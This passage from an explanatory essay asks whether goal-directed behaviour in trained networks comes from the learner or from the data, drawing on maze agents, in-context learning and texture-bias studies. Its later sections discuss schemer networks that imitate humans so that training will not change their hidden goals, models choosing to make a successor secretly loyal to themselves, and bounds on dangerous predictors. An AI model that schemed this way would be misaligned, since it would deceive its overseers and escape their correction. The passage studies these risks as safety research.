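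Brown and Young reproduced much of this with a simple model. It describes an object by a list of features, $\phi$, and an agent by ten numbers, $w$. A matrix $S$, the same for all agents, says how readily training on one feature affects the value of each feature. The value of an object is $\phi \cdot Sw$, and training on it moves $w$ until that value reaches a fixed target, $1/\tau$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

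A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an old feature can limit how much value a new one gains. Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and features do not affect one another. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. A black cross then starts at 0.5 because of "cross", so further training on it adds only 0.5, raising "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25. An agent trained on the black cross alone would give "black" a value of 0.5.

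The researchers fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 79 percent of pairs, or 88 percent on a measure that also accounts for episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last training goal did clearly worse, at 72 and 77 percent. A version that used both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model. The first stage of training therefore works much like a built-in preference during the second, although this preference came from data.

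### Coherent goals or trained goal-reaching

One could read the consistent preferences as a sign that the learner tends to produce coherent goals. The training data did not determine the choice between most pairs of objects, so the agents could have wandered, frozen or chosen erratically when they met an unfamiliar pair. But most of their choices fitted a ranking, which included colours and shapes absent from training.

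The other reading is that training taught the agents to reach objects, and the tests only showed which objects attracted them. In every training history, agents were rewarded for reaching an object, over millions of moves in mazes that kept changing. A fixed route would have failed, so the data were not ambiguous between having a goal and having none. The consistent ranking may also have a simple explanation. An agent that heads for whatever looks most like its training goal will choose consistently, because similarity to that goal ranks all the objects.

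The second reading is better supported for agency itself. The first is still plausible for coherence, since nothing forced the network to treat unfamiliar objects in such an orderly way. But all the agents had the same learner, so any systematic differences between them come from the data. Without a second learner with a different architecture or algorithm to compare, the study cannot show how much of the coherence is due to this learner.

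Brown and Young's model includes a parameter with a fitted starting value of −0.372, which they describe as a slight prior against pursuing any goal. This value does not directly measure the learner's bias, because they inferred it from the choices of trained agents and did not measure it in untrained networks. A model with a different form might also have given another value.

The preference for shape may not be a general property of such learners. Langosco and colleagues trained a similar kind of network, also with reinforcement learning in mazes, to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour instead of shape. The networks, images and mazes all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which difference reversed the preference.

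A better test of agency would use a single maze with a fixed start and a fixed object, so that a learner could fit the data either by memorizing a route or by seeking the object. Training several learners on this maze, and then on increasing numbers of varied mazes, would change both the learner and the data, and would show which learners start seeking the object sooner.

### Data and architecture together

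The clearest example of changing both the data and the learner comes from research on in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the input without changing the weights. For instance, a language model can learn a made-up word from two or three uses in a prompt. In-context learning is not agency, but both raise the question of whether an ability comes from the training text or the architecture.

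In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a ninth for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times in the sequence. A network could therefore copy the label from the sequence or recall it from earlier training. Each class kept the same label throughout the main experiments, so both methods gave the same answer. This makes the data ambiguous in the sense used for the corridor.

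The test that separated the two methods used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which a network could get right only by using the sequence. Transformers learned to do this when the training data were bursty and contained many rare classes, and they did better as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600. When the data lacked these properties, they relied on memory.

The researchers then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks that had the same number of layers and parameters. Even when trained on data that worked well for transformers, the recurrent networks never did better than chance at in-context learning. In these experiments, in-context learning required both a transformer and suitable data. The architecture and the data therefore interacted, meaning that the effect of changing one depended on the other.

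### Later corrections

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 architectures and more than 1,500 training runs, setting the share of bursty sequences to 0, 50, 90 or 100 percent. At 0 percent, no architecture learned in context. All the runs reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, so poor fit does not explain the differences. The table shows how the architectures behaved on average as the share of bursty sequences rose.

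| Architecture | Share of bursty sequences at which in-context learning became common |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, Hyena | 50% |
| GPT-2, Mamba, H3, RWKV | 90% |
| RetNet, S4, two convolutional and three recurrent networks | Not common even at 100% |

This is the same measure of strength as the threshold in the corridor. Llama 2 and GPT-2 are both transformers, yet GPT-2 needed stronger evidence in the data. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two designs represent each item's position.

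In their best runs, all three kinds of recurrent network learned in context, although the averages don't show this. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks never do. Lee and colleagues attribute these successes to lucky settings. The recurrent networks therefore have a strong preference for memorizing, not a restriction that makes in-context learning impossible.

Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), much simpler networks with neither attention nor recurrence, can also learn in context. In one task from *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024), the input gave several pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to apply the rule to a new case. When trained on a small pool of rules, both MLPs and transformers memorized the pool. With a larger pool, both worked out the rule from the input, though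 the transformer made this switch with a somewhat smaller pool. With equal computing power, the MLPs did about as well as transformers, but they failed at this task when the input contained more than 26 examples. *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise reports that transformers improve as the number of examples in the input grows, while MLPs do not.

*Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) proves that a version of the MLP can, in principle, approximate the same broad class of in-context functions as a transformer. The transformer's advantage must therefore come from how easily it learns these functions.

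The length of training also changes the result. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on varying numbers of tasks. The networks memorized the tasks when there were few and learned a general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorizing. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorizing fits the training tasks better but is more complex, and its better fit counts for more as training continues. A table of results by architecture and data therefore describes only one training length, and its entries could change with more training.

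### A preference for texture

People can also credit an architecture with a preference that depends heavily on the data. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognizing images, became known for a "texture bias" after Geirhos and colleagues tested them on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. When shown a knife with elephant skin, the networks tended to answer "elephant", while people answered "knife".

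Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used images of a large letter made of many small copies of another letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the architecture did not force them to rely on texture.

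The researchers then trained the network ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and altered their appearance. In the standard version, the network followed shape in 19.5 percent of the cases where it identified either the shape or the texture. Distorted colours, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training raised this to 62.2 percent. Replacing the network's convolutions with attention made little difference: the attention version followed shape in 20.2 percent of cases, and a matched convolutional network did so in 23.2 percent.

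One part of this study crosses architecture with the way the researchers cropped the training photographs. These are the shares of choices that followed shape:

| Architecture | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |

Cropping from the centre adds about 9 points for either architecture, and AlexNet scores about 9 points higher with either kind of crop. The two factors barely interact, so each has a clear effect of its own. But the pattern did not hold for every architecture Hermann and colleagues tried, as centre crops added only 4.6 points for VGG16.

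Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also criticize the original test because its pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of making networks choose between shape and texture. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28 percent when small-scale shapes were scrambled. With a modern training recipe, it kept 62 percent after the same scrambling. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The supposed preference of the architecture therefore depended on both the test and the training.

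### Why shares of credit depend on the order

When two factors interact, it may be impossible to say how much of a result is due to each. The next table gives invented agency scores for two learners, each trained on plain data and on data with many examples of agents pursuing goals. A score is the share of runs that pass an agency test.

| | Plain data | Agent-rich data |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
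| Learner B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Going from learner A on plain data to learner B on agent-rich data raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. If we switch the learner first, the score stays at 0.1, so we attribute none of the increase to the learner and all 0.8 to the data. If we switch the data first, the score rises to 0.2, so we attribute 0.1 to the data and the remaining 0.7 to the learner. Both calculations are correct, and there is no reason to prefer one order over the other.

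A common compromise is to average over the orders, which gives the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The learner then gets 0.35 and the data 0.45. What the average does is clearer if we calculate the interaction, which is the effect of switching the learner on agent-rich data minus its effect on plain data:

$$(0.9 - 0.2) - (0.1 - 0.1) = 0.7$$

Averaging gives half of this 0.7 to each factor because the rule treats them alike. The effect needed both factors, and nothing in the experiment shows that each caused half of it.

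The average also depends on how finely we divide the factors. Suppose learner B has a new architecture and a new optimizer, and changing only one of them has no effect on any score. The three factors can now be changed in six orders, and averaging over all six attributes 0.33 to the data and 0.23 each to the architecture and optimizer. The learner's total rises from 0.35 to 0.47, although every system behaves as before.

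Changing the scale doesn't remove the interaction either. Some interactions disappear when we measure in odds or logarithms instead of percentages. This one can't, because switching the learner has no effect on plain data and a large effect on agent-rich data, and that remains true on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar argument about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people each lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Genes and environment are often more like the second pair, because the effect of a gene can depend on the environment.

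Lewontin particularly criticized attempts to infer causes from variance, a measure of how much individuals differ. Statisticians can divide a population's variance into parts associated with genes, environment and their interaction, but the result depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. Similarly, dividing the variance in systems' scores between learner and data depends on which learners and data are common. In the next table, the scores are the four above, half of the systems use each learner, and only the share of systems trained on agent-rich data changes.

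| Systems trained on agent-rich data | Variance from learner | Variance from data | Variance from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 90% | 77% | 14% | 9% |

Someone who surveyed the first population would conclude that the learner hardly matters, and someone who surveyed the third would conclude that it matters most, even though the two learners are the same in both. For example, if nearly every developer trains on similar human text, most of the remaining variation in agency could come from differences between learners, even if none of the systems would be agentic without that text.

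### What can still be reported

The four scores remain meaningful, and so does each comparison between them. For learner B on agent-rich data, switching to plain data would lower the score by 0.8, and switching to learner A would lower it by 0.7. A developer who wants less agency can use both facts. The two reductions add up to more than the 0.8 difference between the highest and lowest scores, but this is a problem only if one treats them as shares of a total.

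The interaction is also worth reporting, with its uncertainty. Because it combines four scores, it takes more runs to measure as precisely as a difference between two. With 100 runs in each cell, the 95 percent interval around an interaction of 0.7 would be roughly 0.57 to 0.83, and with ten it would be about 0.3 to 1.1.

Two kinds of data are a small sample, however. Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which describes how each genotype develops across a range of environments. For learners, the equivalent is a curve of agency scores as the data gradually change. In the corridor, we would plot how often each learner returns a lamp-seeker as the lamp appears on the left in more and more episodes. The point where a curve passes one half is that learner's threshold, and the distance between two curves at each point shows how much the choice of learner matters there. If the curves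 cross, which learner leans further toward agency depends on the data, so anyone comparing them has to state which data they mean.

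## Whether agency copied from agent-generated data counts as bias

A language model's output can look like the work of someone with goals simply because people with goals wrote its training text. Whether such output shows a bias toward agency depends on what the model has learned. It may reproduce only the surface of the text, it may also represent the people who wrote it, or it may have goals of its own.

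### Predicting a driver and being one

In an invented version of the corridor, people drive the robot by typing "left" or "right", and a network learns to predict what they type. The lamp is at each end equally often, and every driver wants the robot to reach it. At least three kinds of network predict the typed words perfectly. A matching network pairs each lamp position with a word. A driver-modelling network infers the driver's goal and predicts what someone with that goal will type. A goal-directed network aims to get the robot to the lamp and types whichever word will move it there.

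Now suppose the network's output controls the robot's wheels, and a note at the start of each episode describes the situation. The lamp is on the left in every row of this table.

| Note | Matching | Driver-modelling | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | left | left | left |
| This driver wants to avoid the lamp | left | right | left |
| The wheels are reversed, and the driver doesn't know | left | left | right |

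With reversed wheels, the accurate prediction is still "left", because that is what the driver will type. The goal-directed network predicts less accurately in order to get the robot to the lamp. Unlike an agent's output, a predictor's output depends on what the writer would do rather than on the output's consequences. Moving the lamp does not reveal this difference, since all three networks follow it. A test of agency for predictors has to change the output's consequences without changing the writer's behaviour.

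### What the two definitions imply

Every network that fits these records types the word that leads to the lamp, so under the fit-relative definition, output that looks agentic is not evidence of bias. This holds only for inputs that the data cover. If one learner continues an unfamiliar kind of page with plans and another continues it with lists, the data may not explain the difference.

A network does not need to represent the drivers to predict the records, because the matching network predicts them just as well. A learner that usually returns driver-modelling networks therefore has a preference for representing agents rather than for being one. A historian can understand why Napoleon invaded Russia without wanting to invade it. The preference disappears if the records include drivers with many different aims, because matching then fails and a network must tell the drivers apart to predict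 the records. Human writing is probably closer to that case, though nobody has established how much choice it leaves the learner.

A learner would be biased toward agency if it favoured predictors with goals of their own over equally accurate predictors without goals. Suppose 100 training runs return 30 matching networks, 65 driver-modelling networks and 5 goal-directed ones. The odds of a goal-directed network are 5 to 95. If the reference measure gives goal-directed networks 1 percent of the weight, the neutral odds are 1 to 99 and the learner's odds are about five times that, so the learner is biased toward agency even though it rarely produces goal-directed networks.

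The data-independent readings measure different things. Drawing random weights shows how often an architecture produces goals by chance, before any training. Averaging over datasets shows whether the learner tends to acquire goals from data in general, including data that no agent's choices produced, such as weather measurements. This comes closest to testing whether the learner would be agentic with nobody to copy. On the strictest reading, a learner would not count as biased if it favoured a goalless predictor on even one ambiguous set of weather records, however often it acquired goals from human text.

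### Learners that adopt the goals they model

One might object that copying agency from the data does not rule out a bias in the learner. If a learner readily adopts the goals it represents as its own, that readiness is a bias, even though the text supplied the goals.

The fit-relative definition supports this objection. Suppose a second learner trains on the same records and returns goal-directed networks in 30 of 100 runs, compared with 5 of 100 for the first. The data explain why the goals concern lamps, but not why the second learner's odds of adopting one are about eight times as high. The objection goes too far only if it treats every goal-like output as an adopted goal.

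In a 2026 post on the persona selection model, Anthropic contrasts two pictures of an AI assistant. In the "masked shoggoth" picture, named after a fictional monster, the language model has its own agency and plays the part of the assistant for its own reasons. In the "operating system" picture, the model is like a simulation engine, and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Only the first picture requires the model to have a goal beyond producing plausible text. Anthropic is unsure how completely the persona selection model explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

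The two pictures are hard to tell apart when the simulated character knows what effect its words will have. If the driver in the corridor knows the wheels are reversed, the accurate prediction becomes "right", which is also what the goal-directed network types. A language model that writes as an AI assistant is often in this position, because an assistant in the text would know that a user or a computer will act on its answer. Dumas repeats an anecdote about models with only predictive training, whose stories sometimes include a character with a magic book that controls the plot. What the character writes in the book becomes part of the model's input, so it influences the rest of the story.

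A system like this can meet the working definition of agency even if the underlying predictor has no goals. Anyone who claims a bias therefore has to say whether they mean the predictor alone or also the character it produces.

### An argument from training history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, on which an agent learns to produce behaviour in response to internal states that track its surroundings. Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, an agent. AlexNet learns to respond to pictures of pandas with "panda" but doesn't seem to pursue anything.

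What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is a learning process that is sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, has this sensitivity. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$, and adjusts it by an amount proportional to

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $a'$ is the best action in the next situation, $s'$. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a current estimate of 2 for opening the door, the expression equals $0 + 9 - 2 = 7$, so the estimate rises. The system comes to open the door because of what lies behind it. In supervised learning, the feedback is the correct answer to the current input, and nothing in it depends on what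 the output causes next.

Butlin compares goals to biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Similarly, a system has a goal if learning preserved its behaviour because that behaviour contributed to reward over a whole episode. The system remains an agent after training stops, because its behaviour still has that history. A language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, since its outputs during training never affected its later inputs.

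Butlin therefore counts a reinforcement learning agent as an agent, but not a network trained by supervised learning to copy it perfectly, even though the two may compute exactly the same function. This means agency in Butlin's sense is not a property of a hypothesis, so no test of hypotheses can measure it. All 100 runs of a purely supervised learner would fail Butlin's criterion, even if every network searched for plans and steered the robot with its wheels reversed.

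Butlin's account is a reasonable answer to what it means to have a goal, but it settles the question of bias by definition. It does show why agency in a supervised network would need explaining. Supervised training never rewards a network for the effects of its outputs, so if the network did act for those effects, the cause would have to be the data or the learner's bias toward some accurate predictors over others.

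### Whether accurate imitation leaves room for a schemer

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that the learner's preferences work against hidden goals. Their main conclusion is about human extinction. They reason that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They also reply to several arguments that imitation could go wrong, including one they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of reinforcement learning.

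That argument compares two networks that fit the training data equally well. One works out what a human would do and outputs it. The other is a schemer, because a "subagent" inside it imitates humans only so that training won't change its goal. Which network a learner returns depends on its fit-relative bias.

Cohen and Hutter first question how the subagent would come to understand its situation. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the world. Predicting people requires knowledge of the world, but the subagent only needs to understand its own effects inside the computation that produces the next prediction. A model of those effects is simpler than one that also connects its choices to events outside that computation.

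Their other reply concerns the weights. The deceptive network must contain a part that computes what a human would do, and the subagent's only useful job during training is to approve that part's answer. A constant "yes" would do the same job with less machinery, so any common inductive bias should replace the subagent with one. The subagent also could not easily protect itself, because approving or rejecting the answer gives it almost no control over how training adjusts a huge number of weights.

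Cohen and Hutter are less confident in this reply because it depends on the architecture. In some networks, the subagent might share weights with the part that imitates humans. They expect the subagent to fade even then, much as a network that recognised both pictures and music would lose its skill with music if it were then trained only on pictures.

The reply works best against a separate, idle subagent. It is weaker if the subagent plans with the same machinery the network uses to predict human planning, since training uses that machinery constantly. Only the goal and the decision to wait would be idle, and they might take up few weights. The argument about beliefs is also weaker for a model whose training text describes how developers train AI systems, because predicting that text already requires some of the relevant knowledge. Neither reply comes with an experiment, so the size of the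 supposed bias against schemers is unknown.

Cohen and Hutter also consider David Krueger's argument that simplicity favours agency. "Achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might return an optimizer instead of an imitator. They answer that the description has to fit the whole dataset, and that people's actions are easy to distinguish from perfect optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a network able to simulate human planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a simulation does nothing unless something carries it out. The driver-modelling network likewise represents a plan for reaching the lamp without adopting it.

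These conclusions apply to pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model. Such systems receive rewards for what their outputs achieve, so neither Butlin's conclusion about predictors nor the case for safe imitation applies to them directly.

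### A predictor designed to have no stake

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would understand agents without becoming one. The paper supports the proposal with mathematical and informal arguments, not with a trained system.

The proposal begins by rewriting the data. Most text becomes a record that a particular source said something, with details such as the date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the society made this claim. The rewritten data states only direct measurements, computed results and proofs as plain fact. A sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" would become evidence about whoever wrote it, and the predictor would have to explain why someone wrote it instead of continuing the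 text in the same voice. The system must also consider whether each source's claim is true, so that asking for the truth differs from asking what people would say.

Training then pushes the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior for the fixed dataset. The loss, the updates and the choice of saved version must not depend on the predictions' effects. For instance, developers could not keep the version that made the fewest errors after release, because it might have done so by steering events toward its predictions. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Separate code that people can inspect withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

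The safety argument concerns imperfect predictors. A predictor is dangerous if its released answers would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing nothing. Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the initialization distribution, meaning the distribution of untrained networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every training step,

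$$\Pr[\text{dangerous}] \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, both invented values, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

This is close to a claim about fit-relative bias. Comparing predictors within a band holds their fit roughly constant, and the initialization distribution acts as the reference measure. If we replace the agency test with a test for danger, and dangerous predictors are rare, then for each band

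$$B_\mu \approx \log \frac{\text{dangerous share after training}}{\text{dangerous share at initialization}} \le \log C_{\text{bad}}$$

A small $C_{\text{bad}}$ means training adds little preference for dangerous predictors. A small $R_{\text{shell}}$ means few networks with random weights are dangerous at any given loss, so it concerns the architecture and the starting weights. The match is not exact, because loss here measures distance from the ideal posterior. Only that posterior has zero loss, so a perfect fit would leave no choice between predictors.

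To explain why dangerous predictors should be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Serious harm to 100 users might require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem does not assume independence, and they offer the figure only as an illustration.

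But the errors would not be independent in a network with a hidden goal, which could make all 10,000 for the same reason. If one network in a million at that loss had such a goal, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. The paper's appendix acknowledges that harmful predictors can be much less rare than expected if harmful errors line up with common directions of variation among predictors. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks favour simple functions, which adds to this concern because many errors with one cause may be simpler than many unrelated errors. The theorem therefore shows what follows if goal-directed predictors are rare, but it does not establish that they are.

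The argument also assumes that the prior and the data are not rigged to produce harm, that training does not greatly increase the proportion of dangerous predictors, and that withholding answers on the basis of the ideal posterior is enough by itself to keep the risk within the limit. Accuracy also requires enough data and computing power, and a network that learns to use factual statements correctly even on subjects where its data contain mostly claims. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting step but give no algorithm that meets them. They exclude misuse and honest mistakes from the guarantee, and say that neither quantity in the bound can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is not small, but failing to find them would not confirm that it is.

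### Changing what the text says about AI

The best controlled evidence on imitation comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. The models had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts of text about AI. One model's data included the ordinary discussion of AI systems. For another, a filter removed most of that discussion, flagging about 9 percent of the web text. The data for two more models included the ordinary discussion plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

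The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before they had any training as assistants. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

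| Text about AI | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Kept, with misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Kept, with aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and unlike the effect of bad examples, it carried over to the held-out questions. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so even the 51 percent result does not show a strong tendency toward misalignment.

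All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with misaligned examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply become whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues did only one training run per condition, so the smaller differences might partly reflect chance, though a drop from 45 to 9 percent is much harder to attribute to it.

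This is an effect of data, since the data changed and the architecture did not. It concerns which dispositions a model shows when it writes as an AI, not whether the model has goals at all. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI character will behave. Building a loyal successor takes as much planning as building a disloyal one, so a model could move from 45 to 9 percent without becoming any less agentic. All four datasets also still contained an enormous amount of writing by and about people pursuing goals, since the filtering targeted text about AI.

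### An experiment without agents in the data

To find out whether agency would arise without agents to copy, we would need to train on data that no agent's choices produced. Ordinary language can't provide this. A filter could remove stories, plans and instructions, but people also write encyclopedias and tables for a purpose. Data from a simulated world would be a better starting point.

Suppose the world contains carts, walls and various objects. In one set of records, drivers steer the carts toward objects. In the other, random gusts of wind push the carts around. The laws of motion are the same in both, and the experimenter makes the records equally long and, as far as possible, equally hard to predict. Several learners train on each set, with many seeds. Every network then brings its earlier training, now part of the learner, to the original corridor episodes, and trains on them until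 it reaches the same training error. Finally, the experimenter moves the lamp. These are invented results for two learners, as the percentage of networks that follow it:

| Earlier training | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Wind records | 20% | 50% |
| Driver records | 70% | 70% |

The two learners would look identical if an experimenter compared them only on driver records, with no earlier training. The wind records show that learner 1 needs examples of goal pursuit, while learner 2 becomes more likely to seek the lamp after learning only how things move. Learner 2 cannot be imitating goal pursuit in this case, because the wind has no goals to copy.

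A further test would look for goals in the predictors before any corridor training. The experimenter could connect a network's predictions to a fan that moves the carts, give the network information about how the fan works, and check whether its predictions become less accurate in ways that keep producing the same outcome. If a network trained on wind records made less accurate predictions that kept pushing carts toward one corner, that would be strong evidence of a goal that came from the learner. If no network did so, that would count against such a bias in this small world, though a language model learns from far more data and might behave differently.
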